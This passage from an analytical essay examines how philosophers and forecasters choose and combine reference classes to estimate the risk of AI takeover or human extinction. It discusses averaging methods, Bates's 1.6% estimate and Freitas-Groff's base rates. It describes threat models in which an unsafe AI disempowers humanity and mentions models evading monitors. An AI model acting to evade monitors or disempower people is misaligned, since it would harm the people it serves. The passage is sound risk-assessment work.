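The result also depends on the order in which the forecaster adds the conditions. Starting with non-biological things that people have made gives Freitas-Groff's dangerous inventions. Adding the condition that the thing be more capable than its makers at nearly everything again leaves no cases. If the forecaster drops that condition, the narrowest usable class is inventions, which have a fairly good record. If the forecaster instead drops the conditions about what AI is made of and who made it, the narrowest usable class is empires and early humans, which have a terrible record.

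Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of men who weigh over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair, where neither class is narrower than the other. Reichenbach thought logic couldn't settle such conflicts and the only remedy was to collect statistics on the overlap, here heavy men with dark hair. If the two classes are powerful newcomers and inventions, the overlap is AI, so his remedy would mean waiting to see what AI does.

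### The broadest class that needs no further splitting

Salmon thought Reichenbach was wrong to aim for narrowness for its own sake, and asked instead whether a property is statistically relevant. Within a class A, a property C is relevant to an outcome B if P(B given A and C) differs from P(B given A). To estimate the chance that a man will be alive in ten years, an insurer should consider his age, his job as a steeplejack and his advanced lung cancer, but not his eye colour or licence plate number. Splitting the class by eye colour would leave less data to use without improving the estimate.

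A class is homogeneous for an outcome if splitting it by any other characteristic would not change the outcome's rate. Salmon's rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class that includes the case. In practice, a forecaster keeps splitting a class until further splits no longer change the rate.

The rule also forbids splits that depend on already knowing the outcome. Someone drawing balls from an urn may treat every third draw as a separate class, but may not do the same with the draws that produced a red ball. The rule forbids moving the American settlers in Texas to the list of colonisers on the grounds that they took over.

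Several classes that people use for AI clearly fail Salmon's test. Invasive species, for example, are not a homogeneous class, because the harm they do depends on whether they are predators and whether they land on an island. A forecaster who splits the class accordingly then has to decide whether AI is more like a predator or a non-predator, and whether the Earth is more like an island or a continent.

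A more serious problem is that nobody can test whether a property that only AI has is relevant. To find out whether being non-biological matters, forecasters would need a record of how non-biological newcomers behaved, and there isn't one. Salmon tells forecasters not to narrow a class when they know of no relevant way to split it. Following this advice strictly would leave AI in the same class as biological newcomers, which treats a lack of evidence about the difference as evidence that it doesn't matter.

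Salmon also allows for weaker kinds of homogeneity. He calls a class epistemically homogeneous when people suspect that something divides it but don't know what, as when some infections respond to penicillin and others don't. He calls it practically homogeneous when they know what would divide it but find it impractical to measure, as with the exact force behind each toss of a coin. Most historical classes are homogeneous only in these weaker senses. A historian who knew enough could probably explain why Mexico lost its independence and Siam kept it, and could go on splitting the class until each part contained only one country.

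Salmon also admits that his rule can fail even with complete knowledge. Suppose that, in a long series of draws from an urn, a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three-quarters of the even-numbered draws are red. Each set of draws could be perfectly random within itself. The second draw is the only one in both sets, because two is the only even prime, and Salmon accepts that it has no single right probability of being red. AI is in much the same position if it is the only powerful newcomer that is also an invention.

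### Kyburg's rules for conflicting classes

The philosopher Henry Kyburg spent much of his career on what to do when reference classes give different probabilities. *Beyond Specificity* (Kyburg 1989) sets out three ways of choosing between them, each with an example about birds.

The first rule is to prefer the more specific class. Most birds fly, but penguins don't, so someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. If AI is like a predator, this rule favours the record of invasive predators over that of all invasive species. Taken to its limit, the rule leads to a class that contains only Tweety, which is useful only if someone has already seen Tweety fly.

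The second rule is to account for how the case came about. Suppose a room has ten cages. Nine of them hold one sparrow and two penguins each, and the tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins. Sparrows make up 180 of the 200 birds, so 90% of the birds in the room can fly. But if someone picks a cage at random and then a bird at random from that cage, the chance that the bird can fly is 9/10 × 1/3 + 1/10 × 171/173, or about 40%. Specificity can't explain why 40% is the right figure, because nobody knows that the bird belongs to any particular subset in which most birds can't fly.

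The same arithmetic affects any count of newcomers. If AI were a random draw from all recorded newcomers, the thousands of introduced plants and insects would outweigh everything else, as the sparrows in the tenth cage do. If the draw first picked a kind of newcomer and then a case of that kind, humans and empires would count for far more. Kyburg's rule works for the room because we know how someone picked the bird. Nobody picked AI this way, so a forecaster has to invent a procedure, and the answer depends on which one they choose.

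The third rule is to prefer a larger sample to a smaller one that it includes. If 75% of 10,000 birds can fly, but only 50% of some 5,000 of them can, Kyburg would estimate the share for all birds from the 10,000. This is a good reason to prefer a count of all attempted takeovers to a list of famous ones. But the rule needs care. In Kyburg's example, 7,500 of the 10,000 birds fly and only 2,500 of those are in the smaller sample, so all 5,000 of the remaining birds must fly. Anybody who noticed this would suspect that the two halves came from different places and would want to know which one Tweety came from.

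Kyburg tentatively concluded that no other rules were needed. But none of the three resolves a conflict between two classes that merely overlap, such as large animals that met humans and dangerous inventions. Kyburg and Choh Man Teng later proposed using a range that covers both figures in such cases. If one class gives a 50% chance of extinction and the other 0.6%, the forecast is between 0.6% and 50%. This avoids false precision, but a range that wide would be little help to the minister setting a budget.

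Kyburg and Teng also keep the figure for a broad class when it is precise and lies inside a vaguer range for a narrower class. An example from Mark Stone shows how this can go badly wrong. A company orders balls for its urns, and 51% of them are red. For its Taiwan division, we know only that the share is between 1% and 52%. The rule gives 51% for an urn from Taiwan, so following it means betting on red, even though nearly every share in that range is below 50%.

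Applying the rule to immigration could lead to the same mistake. Suppose that 0.1% of all immigrant groups have taken over the country that admitted them, and that the rate among groups that became stronger than their hosts could be anything from 0% to 90%. The rule would give 0.1% even for a group that everyone agreed had become stronger, although that number comes almost entirely from groups that stayed weak.

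### Choosing a class as choosing a model

The law professor Edward Cheng took up the problem because lawyers can exploit it. A woman who blames her cancer on a chemical spill will compare herself with women under fifty with no family history of cancer, and the company will compare her with smokers. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009), he argues that a jury's intuition is little help, because each side will offer a plausible class that favors its case.

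A drug case shows how odd the choice of class can look. Customs officers caught Charles Shonubi at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier trips, and the court needed an estimate of how much he had carried on them. According to Buchholz, the estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. It isn't obvious why the class should have been Nigerian smugglers and not all smugglers at that airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using toll collectors as the class would have put the estimate near zero.

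Cheng argues that choosing a class is the same task as choosing a statistical model, and that statisticians already know how to compare models. Suppose a researcher wants to predict students' grades from how long they study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the relationship. A very wiggly curve will pass close to every point, but it will predict the next students' grades badly because much of what it fits is chance variation. A class that is too broad fails in the same way as the straight line, and one that is too narrow fails in the same way as the wiggly curve.

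One common way to balance the two is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. The standard formula is AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. A better fit lowers the score, each extra quantity raises it by 2, and the model with the lowest score wins. Here are the scores for three ways of grouping the 111 countries to predict whether Europeans colonised them:

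| Grouping | Rates to estimate | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All countries in one class | 1 | 103.6 |
| The Americas and everywhere else | 2 | 94.8 |
| Each country in a class of its own | 111 | 222.0 |

The Americas justify a separate class, because Europeans colonised all 25 countries there and only 67 of the 86 elsewhere. Giving every country its own class fits the past perfectly, since each rate is then either 0% or 100%, but the penalty for so many classes is enormous and the model gives no forecast for a 112th country. The exact scores aren't very reliable, because the calculation treats the countries as independent, which they weren't. But they allow a numerical comparison between ways of dividing the countries, which Reichenbach left to judgement.

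Cheng acknowledges that the criterion can only rank the classes somebody has proposed, because nobody knows how to find the best possible model. That is enough for a court, which only has to decide which side's class is better. The sides in the dispute about AI also propose classes, so the method might seem to suit that dispute too.

AIC can only compare models that predict the same recorded outcomes. A model of colonies and a model of inventions describe different data, so their scores can't be compared. Pooling all the newcomers and adding a variable for being non-biological wouldn't help either. Every newcomer in the data would have the same value for that variable, so it would raise the AIC by 2 without improving the fit. Choosing the model with the lowest AIC would therefore mean leaving the variable out, however much it matters for AI.

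The mathematician James Franklin replied that it is simpler to ask which features are relevant. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), he defines relevance much as Salmon does, but adds that people can know it either by measuring a correlation in the data or by relying on what they already know about the subject. The court in Shonubi's case, for example, did not need statistics to see that his job on the bridge was irrelevant. Such knowledge can be wrong, so Franklin wants experts or lawyers to cross-examine it.

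This approach is more promising for AI than any formula, because even without past cases we have reasons to think that some of AI's features matter. A newcomer that can copy itself in minutes will grow faster than one that has to raise children, and a newcomer that doesn't eat has no reason to hunt. But these arguments rely on reasoning about causes, so the choice of class for the outside view rests partly on an inside view.

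Franklin's ideal class contains every case that shares all the relevant features. When that class is too small or empty, only wider classes are left, and he calls the problem of combining them unsolved. He quotes an old example about Jones, a Texan philosopher. If 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has counted Texan philosophers, there is no agreed way to estimate the chance that Jones is a millionaire. Franklin thinks any combination of figures so far apart, such as their average of 50%, is unreliable. One may have to argue about whether being Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth.

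Buchholz thinks deep neural networks can sometimes escape the trade-off between fit and complexity. In some settings they fit their training data perfectly, using a huge number of features, and still predict new cases well, which is roughly like drawing reliable conclusions from a very narrow class. But he makes this claim only for large datasets with many features, such as collections of images. A list of a few dozen conquests is too small to qualify, however many facts historians know about each one.

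### Many predictions and a single one

The most encouraging result applies to people who make many predictions of the same kind. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital with two models that estimate each patient's chance of coming back within twelve weeks. Both models fit all the statistics checked so far but disagree about many patients, so the choice between them might seem arbitrary.

It doesn't, because it can turn the disagreement into a new reference class:

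1. Find the patients for whom the first model's estimate is much higher than the second's, and separately those for whom it is much lower. Take the larger group.
2. Count how many patients in that group actually came back. If the first model predicted 30% on average and the second 10%, at least one of them must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, whatever the true figure is.
3. Correct the model that was wrong, which reduces its average squared error.
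4. Repeat until the two models rarely disagree by much.

The process has to end, because each correction reduces the error by at least a certain amount and the error can't fall below zero. Roth and Tolbert calculate that two models that start out fairly good would need on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 patients to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of patients. Two forecasters with enough data therefore can't keep disagreeing widely about a large share of cases while both remain equally well supported, so their initial choice of classes matters much less than one might expect.

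The method doesn't settle the probability for any one patient. The two models may give different probabilities for a few people, and even where they give the same one, a different pair of models might have matched on another number. Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem of assigning a probability to an individual with Alfred, who attended a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians, and Alfred is the only spectator who is both. His chance of having paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a Boy Scout or a Canadian.

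The counts in this puzzle show that Alfred paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. None of the three percentages would have shown this. The deduction works only because all the counts came from one crowd and included Alfred's own payment. The counts of mammoths, colonies and inventions don't include the outcome for AI, so no such deduction is possible.

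For this purpose, the arrival of advanced AI is a single case. The second step of the hospital's procedure requires outcomes, and people will learn this one only after the forecast has stopped being useful. If the outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to correct the model. Forecasts of 1% and 50% could therefore both fit the historical record until the event itself. Eight billion people will each survive or not, but their fates depend largely on the same event, so they are closer to one observation than to eight billion.

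Forecasters could instead break the arrival into many smaller predictions, such as whether the next model will try to evade its monitors or how many jobs an industry will lose this year. People can check these predictions, and methods like Roth and Tolbert's could reduce disagreement about them. But to use them to forecast the fate of humanity, a forecaster would have to assume that the small events and the large one belong in the same class. The Indian merchant of 1750 could have made hundreds of accurate predictions about European traders and still have been wrong about what happened next.

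## Combining base rates from several classes

A forecaster who can't justify picking one reference class for AI can use several and average their base rates. The rates for powerful newcomers are far apart, so the result depends heavily on the kind of average, and forecasters disagree about which kind to use.

### Two kinds of average

The weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each class's rate by a weight and adds the results. If the rates are p₁ to pₙ and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the formula is:

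p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Its main rival is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, or o = p/(1 − p), so 50% means odds of 1 and 5% means odds of 1/19. The forecaster raises each class's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and turns the answer back into a probability:

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and then p = O/(1 + O)

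With three equally weighted classes, the geometric mean of the odds is the cube root of the product of the three odds. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so some writers call this method averaging log odds.

Suppose three classes have extinction rates of 50%, 5% and 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but real classes differ by at least as much. The arithmetic mean is 55.1%/3, or 18.4%. The odds are 1, 0.0526 and 0.0010, their product is about 0.0000527, and the cube root of that is 0.0375, which is a probability of 3.6%. The two means also react very differently to changes in the lowest rate:

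| Rates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 5% and 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| 50% and 5% only | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| 50%, 5% and one in a million | 18.3% | 0.4% |

The highest rate dominates the arithmetic mean. The 50% class supplies 16.7 of the 18.4 percentage points, so lowering the smallest rate from one in a thousand to one in a million barely changes the result. The geometric mean of the odds responds to ratios, so making one of three odds a thousand times smaller makes the pooled odds ten times smaller, and a single rate of zero makes them zero.

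The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one class is the right model and each class is equally likely to be right. If 50%, 5% and 0.1% of the balls in three urns are red, and someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, the chance that it is red is 18.4%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.6%, and anyone who took bets on red at that probability would lose money on average. The geometric mean has no equally simple justification, and its supporters mostly cite how well it has pooled different people's forecasts.

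### Weighting cases by similarity

Both averages take classes as their units, so a class of ten cases can count for as much as a class of a thousand. A forecaster could instead put every past case in one list and give each a weight for how closely it resembles the new one. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, use the example of a physician who has to give a patient a prognosis. Their formula is:

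P = (s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + sₙPₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here sᵢ is how similar past case i is to the new one, and Pᵢ is the forecast the physician would make from that case alone. If each past case alone would lead her to expect the same outcome for the new patient, P is the share of past patients who had a given outcome, with more similar patients counting for more.

Billot and colleagues prove that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, anyone whose beliefs meet one main condition must be using a formula like this. The condition is that the forecast from two sets of records together is a weighted average of the forecasts from each set. In a comment on the paper, Wang (2019) extends the proof to lists in which several cases lead to the same forecast. Lists of newcomers fit this description because all the cases that ended in extinction lead to a forecast of extinction.

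The condition prevents forecasters from taking trends into account. Of the 111 countries described earlier, Europeans had colonised 32% by 1800, 44% by 1880 and 83% by 1936. Someone who knew only the 1800 figure or only the 1880 figure might have forecast the same share for 1936. Someone who knew both would have seen that the share was rising and could sensibly have forecast more than 44%.

Similarity weights also show that a plain average of classes gives more weight to each case in a smaller class. Suppose the class with a 50% rate contains 10 cases, the class with a 5% rate contains 100 and the class with a 0.1% rate contains 1,000. If all 1,110 cases are equally similar to AI, the pooled rate is 11/1,110, or 1%. The plain average of the three rates is 18.4%, which counts each case in the smallest class as much as 100 cases in the largest. This may be reasonable if the small class contains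 empires and the large one contains garden plants, but the forecaster should state that assumption.

The proof doesn't include a way to derive the similarity weights. The method works best on a long list of cases with the same features recorded for each, such as a hospital's patient records, and forecasters have no such list for AI.

### Letting each class have its own rate

Statisticians who compare hospitals or schools often use a hierarchical model. It assumes that each class has its own true rate, and that all these rates come from one common distribution. If class j has nⱼ cases, of which xⱼ had the outcome, the model is:

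xⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, θⱼ), where each θⱼ comes from a distribution shared by all the classes

If the classes' base rates are assumed to come from a shared distribution, data from each class affects the estimates for the others. With one common choice of distribution, the estimate for a class in which x of n cases had the outcome is (x + km)/(n + k), where m is the average rate across classes and k is larger when the classes are more alike. Suppose m is 10% and k is 10. A class in which 2 of 5 cases had the outcome gets an estimate of 20% instead of 40%, because five cases are weak evidence that it differs from the rest. A class with 200 of 500 gets an estimate of 39%.

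The model is useful for AI because it can predict the rate for a new class that has no cases yet. If we assume that the log odds of such rates follow a bell curve, fitting the curve to the same three invented rates gives a new class a median rate of 3.6%, a mean rate of about 20%, and a 95% range from 0.004% to 97%.

The curve's median is the geometric mean of odds, and its mean is close to the arithmetic mean. The two averages can therefore measure different things about the same curve. A new class is equally likely to have a rate above or below the median of 3.6%, while the mean of 20% is the chance that the outcome happens in a case from that class. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean.

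The enormous range also shows how little a forecaster can infer about a fourth class from three. The range should be even wider, because the calculation treats the centre and spread of the curve as known when they are estimated from only three points. A hierarchical model is a good choice when there are dozens of classes of the same kind and the new one could plausibly be another of them. For AI, a forecaster has only a handful of classes, and mammoths, colonies and inventions are not much alike.

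### The dispute over means

Freitas-Groff refers readers to the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla on which average to use. Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling forecasts, partly because the arithmetic mean ignores information from extreme forecasts. If an outsider puts the chance of an event at 10% and a well-informed insider puts it at 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the insider instead says 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

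Tests on real forecasts support Sevilla, though the differences are small. Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled 1,300 people's answers to 69 questions about world politics, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight, the average squared error was 0.116 for the geometric mean and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Without that weighting, the geometric mean's error was 0.130, so the weighting mattered more than the kind of average.

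Another of Sevilla's arguments concerns new evidence. Suppose forecasters learn something about AI that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. A forecaster could average the three invented rates and then update, or update each rate and then average. The geometric mean gives 27% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 69% if the forecaster averages first and 42% if they update first, which looks like a serious defect.

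But the evidence should also change the weights. It was more likely under the 50% class than under the 0.1% class, so the 50% class deserves more weight afterwards. With the adjusted weights, updating before averaging also gives 69%. The arithmetic mean is therefore consistent as long as the forecaster treats the classes as rival hypotheses and keeps updating their weights.

Alex Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objects that taking the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. One expert gives them chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, and two others use the same numbers but each put the 50% on a different event. The geometric mean of odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A forecaster could scale the results up, but then the answer for one event would depend on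 whether anybody had asked about the others. On the four-outcome scale, the estimated risk of extinction could change because someone asked separately about mass death.

Mennen also points out that one unreliable source can shift an average of log odds by any amount, while an arithmetic mean of probabilities always stays between zero and one. A reader countered that if nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make tickets look like an excellent buy. Another reader replied that the tenth person sometimes knows better. Nine people might estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence by calculating how rare a random sequence of that length is, while the tenth looks it up and finds that it belongs to the virus that causes COVID-19. Someone who sees only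 the ten estimates can't distinguish this case from the lottery.

Most of this dispute is about forecasts from people who have each thought hard about the same question, and these differ from base rates. Someone who forecasts 1 in 10,000 may have a good reason to be so confident. One reader of Mennen's essay simulated experts who had seen different amounts of the same information, and averaging log odds did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had seen more. But a class has a rate of 0.1% rather than 50% because a smaller share of its cases ended in extinction, not because it contains more information about AI.

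Sevilla later recommended the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. Reference classes seem closer to such models than to well-informed forecasters, because AI can't behave both like an average invention and the way humans behaved towards mammoths. The arithmetic mean is therefore the better default for combining their base rates, with low weights for classes that fit badly.

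Neither mean is right if the classes provide independent evidence. In an example of Mennen's, two experts both start at 50%, find separate evidence, and end at 25%. Any average of their forecasts is 25%. But each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event, so together they have 9 to 1 against, and the combined probability is 10%. If both had instead risen from 10% to 25%, the average would be the same, but the combined probability would be 50%.

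The right average also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. If one model gives a civilisation a 10% chance of collapse each year and another gives it 0.1%, its expected lifetime is 10 years under the first and 1,000 under the second, or 505 years on average if the models are equally likely. Averaging the yearly risks first would give about 20 years with the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and 96 years with the geometric mean of the odds. Working out the answer under each class and averaging at the end is safer.

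### Bates and the 1.6% estimate

The choice of mean can turn a worrying forecast into a fairly mild one. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, compared with the 15% the organisers had suggested.

Bates used a model of Carlsmith's in which a catastrophe requires six steps, including people finding safe systems harder to build than unsafe ones and an unsafe system gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts, for the probability of each step given the ones before it. Multiplying the pooled answers gave 18.7%, and asking directly for the overall risk gave 23.2%.

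Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew a random answer for each of the six steps, possibly from six different people, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of all 5,000 results. A single low answer makes the product low, and a high answer at another step can't offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

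Critics replied that a plain average of the same simulations was 9.65%. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so simulating can't by itself lower the expected risk. The fall from 9.65% to 1.6% came entirely from the choice of mean. The 18.7% isn't a fair starting point either, because Bates had pooled the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, which is usually higher than the arithmetic mean for answers near 100%.

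Bates accepted that people could argue about which figure represents fair betting odds, but cared more about the spread. One reply to critics used the example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If a bad electrician wired some houses, which have a 50% risk, and all the others have a 1% risk, the owner should find out who did the wiring rather than prepare for a 10% risk. This is good advice if the facts can be discovered. But the simulated worlds came from disagreement between survey respondents, and some respondents' optimism doesn't mean that a matching share of possible worlds is safe.

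The method also assumes that the answers for different steps are unrelated, a weakness Bates acknowledges. Suppose a model has two steps, and half the people asked say 10% for both while the other half say 90%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average risk of 25%, while keeping each person's answers together gives 41%.

A more basic weakness is that the model has only one route to disaster, so every extra doubt lowers the estimated risk. In a model with several routes, each enough to cause disaster, a high probability for any one of them would make the total high. Bates found no other published model with probabilities for each step, and warned that the result holds only if the single-route structure is right.

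### What Freitas-Groff's averages come to

Freitas-Groff calculated both means for historical classes instead of opinions. Estimates within a class start with equal weights. They lose weight if they largely repeat one another, and occasionally gain some if the intuitive case for them is strong. Across classes, the most weight goes to newly capable species, followed by other alleged threats to humanity, with far less for inventions, product defects and AI systems so far. These are the overall results:

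| Period | Extinction, arithmetic | Extinction, geometric | Share of resources, arithmetic | Share of resources, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten years | 1.0% | 0.007% | 14.1% | 0.8% |
| First fifty years | 3.75% | 0.032% | 15.7% | 25.8% |
| Whole lifetime | 5.0% | 0.13% | 33.0% | 3.3% |

The arithmetic mean for extinction over fifty years is more than a hundred times the geometric mean. For the species class alone, the arithmetic mean is 6.69% and the geometric mean is 0.52%, though Freitas-Groff's section on that class gives 8.24% and 0.91% for what seem to be the same quantities. Depending on how the classes are combined and interpreted, the prior for human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the expected share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranges from 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as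 far-fetched, but that most of the classes don't make doom more likely than not.

The 25.8% for resources is probably a mistake. It is nearly eight times the 3.3% for AGI's whole lifetime, although a longer period should allow more takeover. It also doesn't fit the weights. The species class has a geometric mean of 0.014% over fifty years, and the highest mean among the other three classes is 55.8%. If the species class has the largest of the four weights, its weight is at least a quarter, so the combined figure can't exceed about 12%. The arithmetic column has problems too. One of its inputs, a forecast of AI's share of the economy, is listed as an average of 30.5%, but the lowest estimate it supposedly averages is 34.3%.

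A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next lowest estimate in its class. For example, plant-eating mammals had no measured effect on island birds, but they are treated as raising a bird species' lifetime risk of extinction by 0.035 percentage points. That number comes from a calculation unrelated to birds, which divides the number of mammals that humans may wipe out by 450 primate species. Bates similarly changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so a respondent who said 100% counted as less certain than one who said 99.9%.

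Such repairs can decide the result. One alleged threat to humanity, a collapse of the vacuum of space, has an estimated yearly probability of 10⁻⁶⁶⁰, which a spreadsheet rounds to zero. Including it with the same weight as the other 15 estimates would have made the geometric mean for its class about 10⁴⁰ times smaller. Few people would want an estimate of AI risk to depend so heavily on a speculation in physics.

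The gap between the means also remains after later adjustments. Freitas-Groff suggests starting from a prior and multiplying its odds by the strength of any further arguments. Ten-to-one evidence of danger would raise a prior of 3.75% to 28% and a prior of 0.032% to only 0.3%.

### What averaging can't repair

Combining overlapping classes counts the same history more than once. Of the 17 estimates behind Freitas-Groff's lifetime extinction rate for the species class, 14 come from extinctions caused by humans, some divided by a number of apes or primates and others not divided at all. Giving repeated estimates less weight helps, but the forecaster has to judge how much they overlap, and a mistake can shift either mean substantially. If a forecaster enters the invented 50% class twice under different names, the arithmetic mean rises from 18.4% to 26.3% and the geometric mean from 3.6% to 7.9%.

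Averaging base rates also makes little sense when the classes measure different outcomes. The share of species that died out is the extinction risk for a species picked at random, but Freitas-Groff's combined figure includes car recalls, and no weighting can turn those into a chance of human extinction.

The base rates for resources are even less alike. One class consists of governments and companies, treated as agents more intelligent than any individual, and measures how much they control. Government spending is 43.7% of the American economy, companies hold somewhat over half of the world's assets, and 99.9% of people are citizens of some state. But states don't own their citizens, many of whom can vote their leaders out. Another class measures how often a major invention transformed the world. That is a probability, while the other figures are shares, so an average of them would be neither.

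The average also depends on which classes forecasters choose to list. Someone who finds 18.4% too alarming could add seven more harmless classes, such as types of household appliance, with rates of 0.1% each. The arithmetic mean would fall to 5.6% and the geometric mean to 0.3%. Averaging therefore doesn't end reference class tennis if each side can keep adding classes. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a list at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a good reason to publish the whole list, but a weaker reason to trust its average.

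### Letting a causal model choose

David Manheim, who has a strong record in forecasting tournaments, argues in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that people only find cases similar because they already have a model of what matters. One of his examples is forecasting Tesla's share price six months ahead. The shares were at $1,800 but had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so their own history was a poor guide. Looking at all shares, all car makers or all companies with huge losses was no better.

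Averaging these classes wouldn't have helped much. In replies to readers, Manheim says that weighting the classes is better than nothing but isn't the real answer. If share prices move roughly at random from their current level, the useful records are of how much prices move, not how high they have been. Once a forecaster has this model, it matters much less which shares the records come from. He recalls using option prices, which reflect how far traders expect a share to move, to easily beat forecasters who had built their own models from past prices.

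He admits that the approach works less well for harder questions, such as how long a particular dictator will live. Kim Jong-un was then 37, and his brother had died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82, but few leaders of small nuclear powers have shared his circumstances. AI is at least as unusual, and its forecasters have no equivalent of an options market with a record of accuracy over thousands of earlier cases.

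Still, a causal model can at least give the weights a meaning. In the historical cases, incumbents seemed to do worst when the newcomers were stronger and had no use for them. A forecaster could therefore treat the three invented rates as rates for three situations, and estimate how likely each situation is:

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Extinction rate in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
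| AI is stronger and doesn't need people | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| AI is stronger but needs people | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| People remain stronger | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The total is 11.6%. It is still an arithmetic mean, but the weights are now probabilities of things that could happen, so people can argue about them with evidence. If robots learned to build and repair power stations without human help, some of the 30% would move to the first row, and each ten points moved would add 4.5 points to the total. Adding seven household appliances to the list wouldn't change the total, because they don't describe a situation that AI and people might be in.

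The model can be wrong too, and a detailed one can make forecasters overconfident. Manheim describes people who forecast COVID deaths by extending a simple trend with wide margins for error. When they switched to a proper epidemic model, they varied its inputs, got a narrow range of results and trusted it. Then schools reopened or treatments improved, and the deaths fell outside the range. A forecaster using the table above could make the same mistake by arguing carefully over the weights while taking the 50% rate for granted. That rate contributes most of the total, and the closest historical evidence for it comes from animals that couldn't bargain or organise.

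## What forecasters have done, and how well it worked

Forecasters can test a method only on questions that eventually get an answer. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, tested its methods in four tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, between 2011 and 2015. Each year its volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The team gave some volunteers, picked at random, up to an hour of training in how to reason about probabilities. One lesson was to start from a comparison class, another name for a reference class.

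Trained volunteers had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. The Brier score measures accuracy and is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. The gains were small, since for an event that happens, a 10% better score is equivalent to raising the forecast from 70% to 71.5%.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the first year, another group learned to think through scenarios instead and improved by 11%. In the fourth year, trained volunteers marked which of ten principles they had used in each explanation, and comparison classes were the only principle with a significant link to better scores. But the volunteers chose when to use comparison classes, so better forecasters may have used them more often. The questions also suited the method, since events such as missile tests happen often enough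 for forecasters to count past cases.

### Analogies for conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, chose questions closer to the subject of newcomers and incumbents. They asked experts to predict what people would decide in eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. In one, two countries had moved troops to their border and one was threatening to bomb the other's new dam. In another, nurses threatened to strike, and in a third, a telecommunications company made a hostile bid for another company in the industry. For each conflict, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

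Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matched each conflict's outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the option matched to the highest-rated conflict as the forecast, even if the expert expected something else.

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
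| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| Closest analogy | 46% |
| Closest analogy, from experts who listed at least two | 56% |
| Closest analogy, from experts who listed at least two and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Green reports in *The Ombudsman* that experts forecasting without the analogies did little better than novices on the same conflicts. In 22 cases, experts who had listed analogies made forecasts that contradicted them. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

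Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all of an expert's analogies. Some gave more weight to the more similar analogies, much as the formula of Billot and colleagues does. The four methods were right 39–40% of the time, less often than using the single closest analogy. With eight conflicts, the difference could be due to chance, but the results don't support averaging long lists of loosely similar cases.

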